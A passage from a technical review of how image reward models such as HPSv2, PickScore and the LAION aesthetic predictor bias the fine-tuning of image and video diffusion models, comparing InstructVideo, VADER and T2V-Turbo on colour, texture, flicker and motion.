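The LAION predictor is biased towards painterly pictures, but it doesn't score all art highly. Taylor and colleagues used it to score 81,444 images from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of mostly modern art. The median score was 5.97 for cityscapes and 5.90 for portraits, but only 4.94 for abstract paintings. Works by Édouard Cortès, who painted Paris street scenes, scored 7.09, while Andy Warhol's scored 5.22. Pop art as a whole scored 5.05 despite its loud colours, so saturation alone doesn't earn a high score. The predictor seems to give higher scores to realistic, conventionally pretty scenes.

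HPSv2 has a clearer connection to illustration. Its prompts cover four styles: animation, concept art, painting and photography. Shen and colleagues found that "painting" was the most frequent word in the training prompts. Strong colour and dramatic light suit paintings, and a scorer trained on such pictures may favour the same qualities in photographs. In their experiments, common style words also steered HPS more effectively than rare ones such as "cyberpunk". This shows that the mix of prompts affects the scorer, but not that it caused the reddish tint.

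The age of a scorer's training data may also contribute to these biases. Shen and colleagues point out that many scorers were trained on images from outdated generators. If the better generators of that time also produced richer colour and more detail, a scorer could have learned to treat those features as signs of quality. They would be poor signs when every image in a group comes from the same strong generator.

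Nobody has tested these explanations directly. That would require training the same scorer twice, once on the original data and once with the colour differences removed, then comparing the generators fine-tuned with each version.

### Noise from the sampler

Flow-matching models need added randomness for GRPO, and Wang and Yu show that the usual way of adding it leaves visible grain in the training images. Let $s$ be the noise level, from 1 for pure noise to 0 for a clean image. A step of size $h$ should end at level $s-h$. The sampler removes some of the noise that the network predicts and adds fresh noise of strength $\sigma\sqrt{h}$. Because the two are independent, their squares add up, and the actual level is

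$$\sqrt{\left(s-h-\frac{\sigma^2 h}{2s}\right)^2+\sigma^2 h}=\sqrt{(s-h)^2+\frac{\sigma^2h^2}{s}+\left(\frac{\sigma^2h}{2s}\right)^2}$$

This is above $s-h$ unless $\sigma$ is zero. For example, with $s=0.5$, $h=0.1$ and $\sigma=0.7$, the step ends at about 0.415 instead of 0.4. The network then treats the image as cleaner than it is, and the excess builds up over the remaining steps. Larger steps increase the error, and GRPO training often uses few steps to save time.

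Wang and Yu replace this rule with one that keeps the total noise at the new level, $s'=s-h$. The predicted noise gets the weight $s'\cos(\eta\pi/2)$ and the fresh noise gets $s'\sin(\eta\pi/2)$, where $\eta$ sets the amount of randomness, so the squares of the weights add up to $s'^2$. When they trained FLUX.1-dev on PickScore, the score rose from 22.06 to 23.90 with the old sampler and to 24.25 with the new one.

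Wang and Yu argue that grain from sampler noise makes scorers rank images wrongly, and they list reward hacking among the problems still to be solved. Liu and colleagues' survey goes further and presents sampler noise as the root cause of reward hacking, because a scorer may mistake grain for "texture detail". The models Wang and Yu trained with the cleaner sampler still often produced images with too much detail. Training on PickScore added texture, and training on HPSv2 sharpened fine detail and the rendering of light and shadow. Wang and Yu write that a higher score does not necessarily mean a better image.

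*MixGRPO* also tried the new sampler and found only a small gain, from 0.367 to 0.369 on HPSv2.1. It attributes reward hacking to the limits of the scorer, not to the training algorithm. *Precise* (2026) confirms that the standard sampler adds excess noise even when the network is perfect, but it criticises Wang and Yu's fix. Their rule treats the network's estimate of the clean image as the image itself, but that estimate is an average over possible images, so the variation among them is lost. Cleaner sampling is worth having because it gives the scorer more accurate images, but it does not change which kinds of image score highly.

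### Proposed corrections

A common remedy is to add a scorer with a different bias. When *MixGRPO* tested DanceGRPO with HPSv2.1 as the only reward, a CLIP measure of prompt fit fell from 0.388 to 0.349. When the CLIP measure was added to the reward, the CLIP score rose to 0.400, but the HPS score reached 0.346 instead of 0.367. Shen and colleagues object that such mixtures only balance one bias against another, such as CLIP's bias toward underexposed images against HPS's bias toward oversaturated ones.

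Their alternative, SRPO, scores the same image with two versions of its prompt. One version has a phrase for the desired quality in front, such as "Realistic photo", and the other a phrase for the unwanted one, such as "CG Render". If $v$ is the image vector and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the two prompt vectors, the reward is

$$v\cdot c_1-v\cdot c_2=v\cdot(c_1-c_2)$$

Suppose reddening the image moves $v$ along a direction $u$ and raises both scores equally. Then $u\cdot c_1=u\cdot c_2$, and reddening the image doesn't increase the reward. If one phrase suits red images better than the other, the effect cancels only partly.

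The share of images with top marks for realism rose from 8.2% to 38.9%, with the HPS score unchanged at 0.289. The same backpropagation method without the paired prompts reached only 5.9%, so most of the gain came from the new reward. The gain is partly due to the phrases specifying realism, the same quality the annotators graded. The LAION predictor takes no prompt, so this form of the correction cannot work with it. For a similar aesthetic predictor, Shen and colleagues subtract the score of a slightly noised copy of the image instead.

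Liu and colleagues' survey describes D²-Align, which tries to remove the bias in the scorer's vector space. It learns a direction along which high-scoring images cluster, then removes each image's component in that direction before scoring. This should help if the direction contains only style, but it could also remove some information about real quality.

Several corrections address the way GRPO magnifies small differences in score. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) reports that HPSv2.1 and CLIP are prone to this problem because they give nearly equal scores to images from the same prompt. *Pref-GRPO* compares the images in pairs and rewards each for the share of comparisons it wins. This delays the collapse, but if the model judging the pairs consistently favoured vivid colour, the most vivid image would still win.

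*HPSv3++* (2026) gives the scorer the generator's capability and the stage of training as inputs. For SDXL images, changing the stage setting from the start of training to the end raised the average spread of scores within a group from 1.24 to 1.60. Because standard GRPO divides scores by their spread, a wider spread helps only if the relative gaps between scores or their ranking also change.

Moving the scorer into the generator's latent space does not remove the problem either. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built such a scorer in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* and still saw stylistic drift and spurious objects after long training. Many developers stop training early, which limits the damage. *Simple Endpoint Reward Finetuning* (2026) compares methods at target scores chosen to give substantial gains without pronounced hacking, such as 23.45 for PickScore. Someone still has to look at the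 images to choose the target.

### From single images to frames

An image scorer pushes video frames in the same direction as still images, because the gradient for each frame comes from the scorer alone. If it scores a still portrait higher when the skin is redder, it does the same when that portrait is frame 7 of a clip. Video studies have reported similar problems, including colour distortion in T2V-Turbo-v2 and cartoonish textures in methods compared with AutoRefiner, which later sections discuss.

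Averaging scores across frames probably changes which biases matter most. In a 16-frame clip, a decorative sparkle that adds 0.02 to one frame's score raises the reward by only 0.00125, while a tint that adds 0.005 to every frame's score raises it by 0.005. Averaging therefore favours changes that last the whole clip, such as those in saturation and gloss, over brief local ornaments. These lasting changes also need not disturb motion or consistency, so measures of flicker can miss them.

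The size of the effect is harder to predict from image studies. Video frames contain motion blur, compression artefacts and awkward mid-movement moments, which are much rarer in the scorers' training images. The generators differ too, and the Janus-Pro results suggest that the same reward can help one model and harm another.

Image studies also cannot show whether the bias affects all frames of a clip equally. The red coat in the previous section's example could take on a constant tint or pulse from frame to frame, and added texture could stay fixed to it or shimmer. To find out, researchers would have to track the same patch of coat through videos generated before and after tuning and measure how its colour and texture change.

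## Direct reward backpropagation: InstructVideo and VADER

Two early studies backpropagated the gradient of an image scorer directly into a video generator, and they differed on whether this harmed motion. In InstructVideo (2023), Yuan and colleagues found that rewarding frames densely made motion less continuous, and that a sparser reward still made colours jitter. Prabhudesai and colleagues warned in 2024 that VADER's reward could make frames identical or incoherent, but reported that they had seen neither problem.

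Both groups worked with models that are small by current standards. Both fine-tuned ModelScopeT2V, which has 1.35 billion parameters and generates 16 frames. In *Video Generation Models Are Good Latent Reward Models*, Mi, Yu and colleagues (2025) tuned a version of Wan2.1 that has 14 billion parameters and generates 81 frames.

### Fine-tuning as editing

Generating every training video from pure noise is slow, so Yuan and colleagues treat fine-tuning as a kind of editing. They take a real clip from ModelScopeT2V's own training data, add noise to it, and let the model restore it. A setting $\tau$ determines how much noise they add. With 20 sampling steps and 1,000 noise levels, the step with index $i$, counted back from the end of sampling, starts at level

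$$d(i)=\frac{1000}{20}(i-1)+1$$

At the default of $\tau=0.6$, the model runs only the last 12 steps, starting at level 551. The noisy clip has lost its detail but keeps a rough structure for the model to refine. HPSv2 then scores frames of the result, and the gradient passes back through only the final sampling step.

The training data consisted of about 20 clips for each of 45 animal species, with no filter for quality. LoRA added 1.58 million trainable parameters, about 0.1% of the model's total. In 20,000 steps of eight clips each, the model processed every clip nearly 180 times, with different noise each time.

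The tuned model produced clearer fur, richer colour and more background detail. Watermarks also became fainter in its output, although they remained throughout the training data. Yuan and colleagues report that motion stayed fluid, but this holds only for the final form of the reward.

### From every frame to the middle frames

InstructVideo reports that motion became less continuous when its first experiments scored frames densely, but gives no figures for this. The first remedy was to score one random frame from each of the four segments described earlier. When the four scores were simply averaged, structures twitched and colours jittered, much like the red coat in the earlier illustration.

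It isn't obvious why scoring fewer frames should help, since random sampling leaves the expected reward unchanged. Part of the reason may be that Adam, a widely used optimizer, divides each update by the recent size of the gradients. When gradients are noisier, Adam moves the weights less in any consistent direction, so sparse scoring may help simply by slowing the drift.

To reduce the jitter, Yuan and colleagues gave frames less weight the further they are from the middle of the video:

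$$R=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S} e^{-\lambda\,|g(i)-F/2|}\; r\big(x^{g(i)},c\big)$$

Here $S=4$ is the number of segments and $g(i)$ is the frame drawn from segment $i$, with frames numbered from 0 to 15. The centre $F/2$ is frame 8, and $\lambda$ sets how quickly the weights fall. The table gives the weights for the plain mean ($\lambda=0$) and for the three values that Yuan and colleagues discuss. The last two rows account for all 16 frames, since every frame in a segment is equally likely to be drawn.

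| | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=0.5$ | $\lambda=1$ (default) | $\lambda=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of frame 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weight of frame 6 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.018 |
| Weight of frame 4 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.018 | 0.0003 |
| Weight of frame 0 | 1 | 0.018 | 0.0003 | 0.0000001 |
| Share of total weight on frames 7 to 9 | 19% | 55% | 80% | 97% |
| Total weight relative to plain mean | 100% | 25% | 14% | 8% |

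At the default setting, three frames account for 80% of the reward and the first four frames together account for about 0.5%, so the reward mostly measures one moment in the middle of the clip.

Yuan and colleagues explain the benefit by noting that frame scores naturally vary over a video, while a plain mean pushes them all to be equally high. The weighted formula still has no term that compares one frame with another, so it can't reward smoothness. The weighting may help by reducing the number of competing corrections. If nearly all the gradient comes from the middle frames, the others change mainly because they share model weights with those frames, and the whole clip tends to change together.

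Their evaluation supports this. They measured HPSv2 on the first frame of each segment (frames 0, 4, 8 and 12), and the average over these frames rose by 0.021 for the animals in the training data. If only frame 8 had improved, its score would have had to rise by about 0.084, to roughly 0.335. The best of the 20 image generators in the HPSv2 paper averages about 0.28, so most likely all four frames improved, even though three of them had weights below 0.02.

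The weights also make the reward weaker overall, as the last row of the table shows. Yuan and colleagues blame signals that are "overly dense or excessively strong". Changing $\lambda$ alters both the reward's strength and its distribution across frames, so it can't separate the two causes. Multiplying a plain mean by 0.14 would test whether a weaker reward is enough. If they used an optimizer like Adam, it would cancel most of such a constant factor, which makes the distribution the more likely cause.

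*Align-a-Video* (Wang and colleagues, 2025), which uses an image generator to edit videos, also rewards a single frame. It optimizes one anchor frame and copies that frame's features to the rest, with the stated aim of avoiding the loss of temporal consistency that reward optimization causes. InstructVideo instead relies on the network to carry the change to the other frames.

Zhang and colleagues chose to score only the last frame for the same reason, after scoring random frames reduced motion in the videos from their fast version of Wan2.1. But rewarding a single frame can make the subject's appearance less consistent over the video, as Mi and colleagues found when they rewarded only the first frame. A later section covers this result.

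### Where InstructVideo broke down

With $\lambda=0.5$, the weights fall off more gently and the total reward is nearly twice as strong as at the default. The HPSv2 score dropped steeply during training, then climbed again. Yuan and colleagues attribute the rise to worse videos, because the scores also became more variable. With $\lambda=2$, the reward signal was too weak.

Removing either the segment sampling or the weights visibly damaged motion in the one example shown, a set of frames from a video of a white dog walking through a park in slow motion. The ablation includes no measurement of flicker or motion, so it doesn't establish how often the damage occurs or how severe it is.

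The amount of noise added to the clips, set by $\tau$, also mattered. Raising $\tau$ from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the model's best score, but training for too long still made the score fall sharply. Yuan and colleagues think a lightly noised clip leaves the model too little room to change. With $\tau$ between 0.6 and 0.9, the score rose only slowly per hour of training. Even at 0.6, the value they chose, they found over-optimization after 20,000 steps, so they stopped training there.

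The table gives average HPSv2 scores for the methods compared. DDPO is the policy-gradient method described earlier. DRaFT, an earlier method for images, uses direct backpropagation and generates each training video from pure noise.

| Method | Animals in training data | New animals | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned, 20 steps | 0.2506 | 0.2502 | 0.2557 |
| Untuned, 50 steps | 0.2542 | 0.2541 | 0.2610 |
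| DDPO | 0.2511 | 0.2524 | 0.2564 |
| DRaFT | 0.2584 | 0.2561 | 0.2644 |
| InstructVideo | 0.2717 | 0.2645 | 0.2682 |

For familiar animals, tuning raised the score about six times as much as increasing the sampling steps from 20 to 50. The gain was smaller on other subjects. All the tuned models in the table used the segment sampling and the centre weights, so the comparison does not show how DDPO or DRaFT would have handled motion without them. InstructVideo also improved structure, colour and detail when ImageReward replaced HPSv2, although the videos had a different style.

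### VADER's method and scores

VADER needs prompts but no videos. One round of training works as follows:

1. Draw a prompt and run the full chain of denoising steps from pure noise.
2. In all but the last $K$ steps, treat the network's noise estimate as a constant, so that no gradient passes through it.
3. Decode a random subset of the frames, score each one, and combine the scores.
4. Send the gradient through the scorer, the decoder and the last $K$ steps, and update the LoRA weights.

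Cutting the gradient off in this way is called truncated backpropagation. Prabhudesai and colleagues set $K$ to 1 in their main experiments. An anonymous project page, *Video Diffusion Alignment via Reward Gradient*, has more measurements. Its abstract is identical to the one on the VADER project site, which names Prabhudesai, Qin and colleagues.

According to the anonymous page, training ModelScope with LoRA and reduced numerical precision took 276 GB of memory. Decoding only some of the frames lowered this to 229 GB, truncation lowered it to 69 GB, and gradient checkpointing, which recalculates intermediate results instead of storing them, lowered it to 33 GB. Truncation saved by far the most memory, and the reasons for using it are mostly practical.

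For the main reward table, Prabhudesai and colleagues trained the text-to-video models on 50 prompts that describe actions. They tested them on prompts about animals riding a bike, playing chess or washing dishes. They trained the image-to-video model, Stable Video Diffusion, on photographs of Labradors and tested it on photographs of Maltese dogs.

| Reward | Untuned, training prompts | VADER, training prompts | Untuned, new prompts | VADER, new prompts |
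|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic, text-to-video | 4.61 | 7.31 | 4.49 | 7.12 |
| HPS, text-to-video | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Aesthetic, image-to-video | 4.91 | 7.83 | 4.96 | 7.64 |

The average aesthetic score of 7.31 is well above 6.5, a level that almost none of the museum images described earlier reached. Human raters preferred VADER's videos to ModelScope's in a test with the HPS reward, described in a later section, but the aesthetic score is not good evidence that the frames are better pictures than the museum's. Training probably found the features that this linear predictor weights most heavily.

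Fine-tuning could make videos collapse into identical or incoherent frames, but Prabhudesai and colleagues write that "we don't find this to happen empirically". They think the generator's original training prevents it, which agrees with the earlier derivation. But VADER's objective has no penalty for moving away from the original model, so a longer run might still lead to collapse.

The paper reports no temporal metric for the runs in the table. Its statement that collapse did not occur is therefore hard to check.

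Prabhudesai and colleagues also tried rewards that use several frames. One was the probability that VideoMAE, a network that classifies actions in videos, assigned to the requested action. Tuning raised this probability from 0.14 to 0.79. For the prompt "A person eating donuts", the classifier often mistook the untuned videos for baking cookies. After tuning, the person's face was more visible and the donut had more colour and sprinkles, which made it easier to tell from a cookie. The reward was meant to capture actions, but tuning raised it partly by changing how things looked.

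For longer videos, VADER took its reward from V-JEPA, a network that predicts hidden parts of a video from the visible parts. VADER generated clips three times the usual length by feeding the last frame back into Stable Video Diffusion. This deformed a teddy bear and disrupted a moving rocket. Rewarding predictable videos fixed these errors. On the anonymous page, the V-JEPA reward raised subject consistency from 0.904 to 0.940 while dynamic degree stayed at 0.833, so the gain did not come from making more of the videos static.

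*Video Consistency Distance* (2025) argues that the V-JEPA reward is still not enough when the video has to match a given picture. V-JEPA measures consistency among all the generated frames, and the tuned model had trouble staying consistent with the starting picture. More broadly, the paper argues that VADER's aesthetic and perceptual rewards work against that goal. For instance, a reward that favours richer colour can encourage the model to depart from a dull starting photograph. The paper's own reward measures the distance between the starting picture and a generated frame.

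### Temporal measurements outside the paper

The anonymous page does report temporal metrics for tuned versions of VideoCrafter2. The most useful comparison scores 700 videos per model on VBench's measures. The videos were generated from the prompts of EvalCrafter, another video benchmark, and none of these prompts appeared in training. The last row uses ViCLIP, a model that compares a whole video with its text.

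| Reward | Dynamic degree | Subject consistency | Motion smoothness | Aesthetic quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.535 | 0.954 | 0.969 | 0.575 |
| Aesthetic and HPS | 0.474 | 0.966 | 0.973 | 0.630 |
| PickScore | 0.373 | 0.967 | 0.973 | 0.609 |
| Aesthetic and ViCLIP | 0.552 | 0.956 | 0.971 | 0.601 |

Mi and colleagues explain that dynamic degree is the share of videos whose estimated motion exceeds a threshold. Tuning on PickScore reduced that share from 53% to 37%, and the combination of aesthetic and HPS rewards reduced it to 47%. These reductions are compatible with the paper's report of no collapse, since the videos did not all freeze, but a developer who wanted moving subjects would consider the reduced motion a defect.

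Consistency and smoothness rose slightly in the same runs, but this doesn't make up for the loss of motion, because stiller videos tend to score higher on both. They also tend to score higher on EvalCrafter's own measure of temporal coherence, which is based largely on how similar neighbouring frames are. That score rose from 55.9 to 60.8 in the PickScore version, which had the least motion.

The scorer may not be the only reason that the model tuned on PickScore shows less motion than the one tuned on HPS. In the code that Prabhudesai and colleagues released, the PickScore model has a LoRA rank of 16, which gives it more capacity to change than the rank-8 model tuned on aesthetics and HPSv2.1. The two models also trained on different prompts, one set about animals and the other about musical instruments. If these are the models that were measured, the differences in rank and prompts may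 also have affected motion.

The ViCLIP result is also ambiguous. Motion rose a little when a video reward replaced HPS, but the ViCLIP score itself fell slightly, from 0.2643 to 0.2628. The video reward may have limited the aesthetic reward's effect, or HPS may have caused the loss of motion in the other run.

On VBench's standard prompts, the result points the other way:

| Measure | VideoCrafter2 | Tuned on aesthetic and HPS |
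|---|---|---|
| Dynamic degree | 42.50 | 66.94 |
| Subject consistency | 96.85 | 95.79 |
| Motion smoothness | 97.73 | 97.06 |
| Temporal flickering (higher is better) | 98.41 | 98.19 |
| Aesthetic quality | 63.13 | 67.04 |

Here dynamic degree rose by 24 points, while consistency, smoothness and flicker all became slightly worse. Part of the increase may come from differences in how the models were tested. The page's figures for the commercial model Gen-2 match those in the T2V-Turbo paper, so the scores for the other models are probably published results rather than new runs. If so, the tuned model may have used a different frame rate or other settings. The EvalCrafter comparison is more trustworthy because, according to the page, each model generated 700 videos from those prompts.

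These models were also tuned much more gently than the ones with the record scores. With the combined reward, VideoCrafter2's aesthetic score rose from 5.22 to 5.80, compared with a rise of 2.7 points in the paper's main table. Even this mild tuning made its videos noticeably less varied. The page reports that the variance among 500 videos from the same prompt, averaged over five prompts, fell by 38% with the combined reward and by 30% with PickScore. The temporal effects of the much stronger tuning remain unmeasured.

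### Explaining the disagreement

The two groups were partly describing different failures. Prabhudesai and colleagues wrote about identical or incoherent frames, while Yuan and colleagues saw twitching structures and jittering colours, which can spoil a video even when its objects and story remain recognisable. VADER's videos could have some jitter or less motion without contradicting what Prabhudesai and colleagues wrote. Neither paper reports a measure of flicker that would settle the question.

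The base model explains at most part of the difference in results. VADER's experiments included VideoCrafter2 and Open-Sora, which may have been more robust to fine-tuning, but they also included ModelScopeT2V with the HPS reward, nearly the same combination that produced jitter for Yuan and colleagues.

Reward density doesn't clearly distinguish the studies either. VADER samples frames at random and weights them equally, so in expectation it optimizes the plain mean that Yuan and colleagues had to abandon. The size of the update doesn't distinguish them, since InstructVideo's LoRA rank was only 4, lower than both ranks in VADER's released models.

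Training length is harder to compare. InstructVideo trained for 20,000 steps, which took more than 11 hours on four A100 graphics cards. VADER trained for about 12 hours on two smaller cards, and the longest run in its truncation test lasted 300 steps. VADER may have avoided damage because it trained for fewer steps. But its HPS score rose by 0.08, almost four times InstructVideo's gain. The prompts differed, though, and the HPS releases may have differed too. If drift depended only on how far the reward had risen, VADER should have shown more damage.

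DRaFT, as Yuan and colleagues ran it, is useful for comparing InstructVideo with VADER. Like VADER, it starts from pure noise and sends the gradient through the last step, but it gained only 0.008 on HPSv2 with the centre weights. VADER's gain was ten times as large, which shows how much the result depends on the learning rate, the prompts and the weighting, even when the algorithm is almost the same.

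The most convincing explanation is that the researchers looked for different things, because this requires no hidden difference between the models and fits the later VideoCrafter2 measurements. But VADER might or might not have also produced jitter on ModelScopeT2V. A fair test would be to train that model once with the plain mean and once with the centre weights, stop both runs at the same HPS score, and compare flicker and motion on new prompts.

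### What a last-step gradient can change

Both methods send the gradient only through the final denoising step, which might seem to protect motion, since little of it can still change there. The formula for that step shows why the protection is incomplete. With the DDIM sampler that InstructVideo uses, the finished latent is

$$\hat z_0=\frac{z_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

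Truncation treats $z_t$ as a constant, so the weights can affect the result only through the noise estimate:

$$\frac{\partial \hat z_0}{\partial\theta}=-\sqrt{\frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_t}}\;\frac{\partial \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)}{\partial\theta}$$

In InstructVideo's 20-step schedule, the last step starts at $t=1$, where the latent is almost clean and $\bar\alpha_t$ is close to 1. If $\bar\alpha_t$ were 0.999, the factor multiplying the noise estimate would be about 0.03, so even a large change in the estimate would barely alter the picture in this step.

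Yet the tuned model's videos have visibly different fur and colour. Much of that change probably comes from the earlier steps, which also use the updated weights. The truncated gradient omits the update's effect on those steps, so an update chosen for its effect on fine texture can also alter motion as a side effect.

VADER's comparison of $K$ values is consistent with this. With $K=1$, training on the aesthetic and HPS rewards first changed fine details, while $K=10$ changed the scene content more. After longer training, both versions changed the content. The combined reward rose from 5.05 to 5.65 in 300 steps with $K=1$, but only from 5.09 to 5.19 with $K=10$.

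Prabhudesai and colleagues present truncation as a way to prevent over-optimization. But their measurements show that it makes the reward easier to raise, so any protection probably lasts only while the changes are confined to details.

Mi and colleagues make a different criticism of last-step rewards, arguing that structure and motion form in the early steps, so a reward applied near the end gives no direct guidance on either and mostly refines visual quality. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar order during training. After learning from 1,400 examples of how a teacher model turns noise into video, their model produced consistent motion with little texture, and its VBench total was 68.8. Training with ImageReward on the last frame then raised the total to 84.9.

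To reward early steps, Mi and colleagues built a scorer from the first eight layers of a video generator. It rates motion quality from the noisy latent, without decoding any frames. They used it to tune four versions of the 14-billion-parameter Wan2.1, applying the reward in the first, middle or last third of the 40 denoising steps, or in all of them. Each version alternated reward updates with ordinary training on real videos. The table also includes a model trained on the real videos alone.

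| Training | Dynamic degree, own test | Dynamic degree, VBench prompts | Human anatomy, own test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 22.0 | 68.1 | 84.2 |
| Real videos, no reward | 44.0 | 62.5 | 92.8 |
| Reward in early steps | 51.0 | 48.6 | 87.5 |
| Reward in middle steps | 51.0 | 76.4 | 89.4 |
| Reward in late steps | 44.0 | 58.3 | 91.5 |
| Reward in all steps | 68.0 | 76.4 | 94.7 |

Mi and colleagues credit the late-step reward with raising the anatomy score from 84.2 to 91.5. But training on real videos without any reward reached 92.8, with the same dynamic degree on their test. The late-step reward seems to have added little on either measure, which supports their criticism better than their own interpretation does.

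The case for rewarding early steps is weaker. Rewarding only the first third increased motion on the paper's own test but reduced it more than any other version did on the VBench prompts. There were only 72 of those prompts, so the fall from 68.1 to 58.3 with the late reward is about seven videos. Rewarding the middle steps did well on both tests, and rewarding all the steps did best overall.

These results come from a reward trained to judge motion, so they can't be assumed to hold for HPSv2 or PickScore. An image scorer would also have trouble in the early steps, where ImageReward gave every image a low score in the experiment by Xu and colleagues. The motion scorer of Mi and colleagues, by contrast, classified videos correctly about 83% of the time in the noisiest fifth of the process, slightly more often than in the cleanest fifth. Extending the reward to the steps where motion forms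 therefore requires a different scorer as well as backpropagation through more steps.

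## Consistency distillation with and without the image reward

Neither InstructVideo nor VADER measured flicker with and without the reward, so they left open whether an image scorer makes videos less steady. Li and colleagues came closest to a controlled test of a per-frame reward with T2V-Turbo (2024), which adds rewards to consistency distillation. They trained students from two teachers, VideoCrafter2 and ModelScopeT2V, with an image reward, a video reward, both or neither, and evaluated each student on VBench. The image reward greatly raised the scores of individual frames but made motion less smooth with both teachers.

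### How T2V-Turbo adds the rewards

T2V-Turbo trains on the loss $L_{CD}-\beta_{img}J_{img}-\beta_{vid}J_{vid}$. The distillation loss $L_{CD}$ compares two single-step predictions of the clean video, the student's own and one made from a slightly less noisy latent. HPSv2.1 scores six random frames of the student's decoded prediction to give $J_{img}$, and a video-text model supplies $J_{vid}$. With ModelScopeT2V as the teacher, $\beta_{img}$ is 2 instead of 1 and $\beta_{vid}$ is 3 instead of 2.

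At the lowest noise level, the student has to return its input unchanged. At every other level, its output only has to match its output at the level just below, so the predictions at all higher levels depend on that fixed lowest level.

T2V-Turbo draws the noise level at random during training, so HPSv2.1 scores predictions made from almost pure noise as well as from almost clean latents. The reward therefore acts directly at the high noise levels where layout and motion form, although HPSv2.1 can still score only single frames. InstructVideo and VADER mostly sent the gradient through only the last denoising step.

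Distillation also leaves room for an image reward to improve the student's frames. Many different videos are compatible with a very noisy latent, so a student trained to minimise a distance tends to predict their average. In *DOLLAR*, Ding, Jin and colleagues (2024) blame this averaging for the low quality of students trained on the consistency loss alone, and the supplement describes their output as overly smoothed. An image scorer usually rates a detailed frame above a smoothed one, so the reward encourages the student to add detail that the noisy latent does not determine. $J_{img}$ does not require this detail to match from one frame to the next.

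### The ablation

The table gives VBench scores for students that generate a video in four steps and for the 50-step teachers. Higher is better for every score, so a higher flickering score means a steadier video.

| Model | Rewards | Temporal flickering | Motion smoothness | Dynamic degree | Aesthetic quality | Image quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoCrafter2 student | None | 99.06 | 98.84 | 42.50 | 54.56 | 52.72 |
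| VideoCrafter2 student | Video | 98.78 | 98.79 | 25.00 | 58.66 | 65.75 |
| VideoCrafter2 student | Image | 97.50 | 97.29 | 47.50 | 63.08 | 72.91 |
| VideoCrafter2 student | Image and video | 97.48 | 97.34 | 49.17 | 63.04 | 72.49 |
| VideoCrafter2 itself | None | 98.41 | 97.73 | 42.50 | 63.13 | 67.22 |
| ModelScopeT2V student | None | 98.51 | 98.00 | 46.11 | 48.99 | 61.98 |
| ModelScopeT2V student | Video | 98.49 | 97.27 | 55.00 | 51.70 | 56.40 |
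| ModelScopeT2V student | Image | 98.46 | 95.83 | 38.33 | 64.69 | 68.86 |
| ModelScopeT2V student | Image and video | 97.99 | 95.64 | 66.39 | 60.04 | 68.09 |
| ModelScopeT2V itself | None | 98.28 | 95.79 | 66.39 | 52.06 | 58.57 |

With VideoCrafter2, the image reward raised the image quality score by 20 points and the aesthetic quality score by 8.5, while the flickering and smoothness scores each fell by about 1.6. VBench computes the flickering score from the mean absolute difference between neighbouring frames, as a share of the full pixel range. The fall from 99.06 to 97.50 therefore means that the average pixel change between frames more than doubled, from about 2.4 to 6.4 brightness levels out of 255.

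ModelScopeT2V changed differently. Its flickering score hardly changed, but smoothness fell by 2.2 points and the share of videos with clear motion dropped from 46% to 38%. Subject consistency rose from 93.06 to 97.64. Less motion and a more constant subject fit the drift towards stillness discussed earlier, but stiller videos would normally also be smoother, so the remaining motion seems to have become jerkier.

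The same student also got worse at giving objects the requested colour. Its score on VBench's colour dimension, which compares an automatic description of the object with the prompt, fell from 85.72 to 76.45. HPSv2.1 takes the prompt as an input and should give the right colour a higher reward, but it may have rewarded certain tints even more. With VideoCrafter2, however, the colour score rose from 79.12 to 84.12.

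The gains in frame quality also call for some caution. VBench measures aesthetic quality with the LAION predictor and image quality with MUSIQ. Both networks rate single pictures and may share some biases with the image scorer used to train the student. Human raters preferred the complete T2V-Turbo to the unrewarded student, but they did not rate the version with only the image reward.

Li and colleagues also tried PickScore and ImageReward in place of HPSv2.1. In their sample frames, the student trained with either reward did better than the one trained without a reward. They give no motion scores for these two runs.

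### Blurry videos score as steady

Blur inflates the steadiness scores of the students trained without the image reward. Suppose a patch of fur has pixels that alternate between brightness 100 and 140. If the fur shifts by one pixel, every pixel in the patch changes by 40, but if blur has turned the patch into an even 120, the same shift changes none of them. Sharpening such a video therefore lowers its flickering score (higher is steadier), even if the new detail follows the animal perfectly.

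The scores suggest that this happened with VideoCrafter2. The student trained without the reward scored only 52.72 on image quality, against 67.22 for its teacher, and its videos were steadier than the teacher's. Some of the steadiness lost after adding the reward must be a normal effect of making the picture sharper.

The teacher is a fairer comparison, since its frames were not blurred by distillation. The student with the image reward matched its teacher, VideoCrafter2, almost exactly on aesthetic quality, but scored 0.9 points lower on flickering and 0.4 lower on smoothness. It had therefore lost some of its teacher's steadiness, possibly because of the reward. The student distilled from ModelScopeT2V with the image reward was slightly steadier than its teacher on both measures, although its videos had far less motion. The teachers' scores come from VBench's public leaderboard, so differences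 in settings could explain gaps this small.

The student trained on the video reward alone recovered most of the teacher's image quality, reaching 65.75, while its flickering score fell by only 0.3 and its smoothness by 0.05. Sharpness can apparently return without much loss of steadiness, but only 25% of this student's videos had clear motion, and a sharp video that barely moves also scores as steady.

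The figures for motion are noisy. VBench measures dynamic degree on 72 prompts, and Li and colleagues generated five videos for each, 360 in all. The rise from 42.50 to 47.50 amounts to 18 videos, and the fall from 46.11 to 38.33 to 28. If the videos were independent, the standard error of each difference would be about 3.7 points, so chance could easily produce the rise but less easily the fall. This calculation leaves out variation between training runs. Each student was trained only once, and a run with another random seed might have drifted differently.

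### Clips from the image-only student

To show what the numbers miss, Li and colleagues put eight videos from the student with only the image reward next to videos from the complete T2V-Turbo, generated with the same random seeds. Three of the faults concern what happens between frames:

- The prompt asks for a motorcycle that accelerates, and the motorcycle moves backwards.
- A rover drives across Mars, and the hills behind it move too.
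- A horse gallops across an open field, and a second horse suddenly runs into the scene.

The motorcycle example fits the invariance argument almost exactly. The hills are more ambiguous because a background would also move in a shot where the camera follows the rover, but Li and colleagues treat the movement as an error. As an image scorer, HPSv2.1 could mark down a frame with two horses when the prompt mentions one, but it can't detect that the second horse was absent a moment before.

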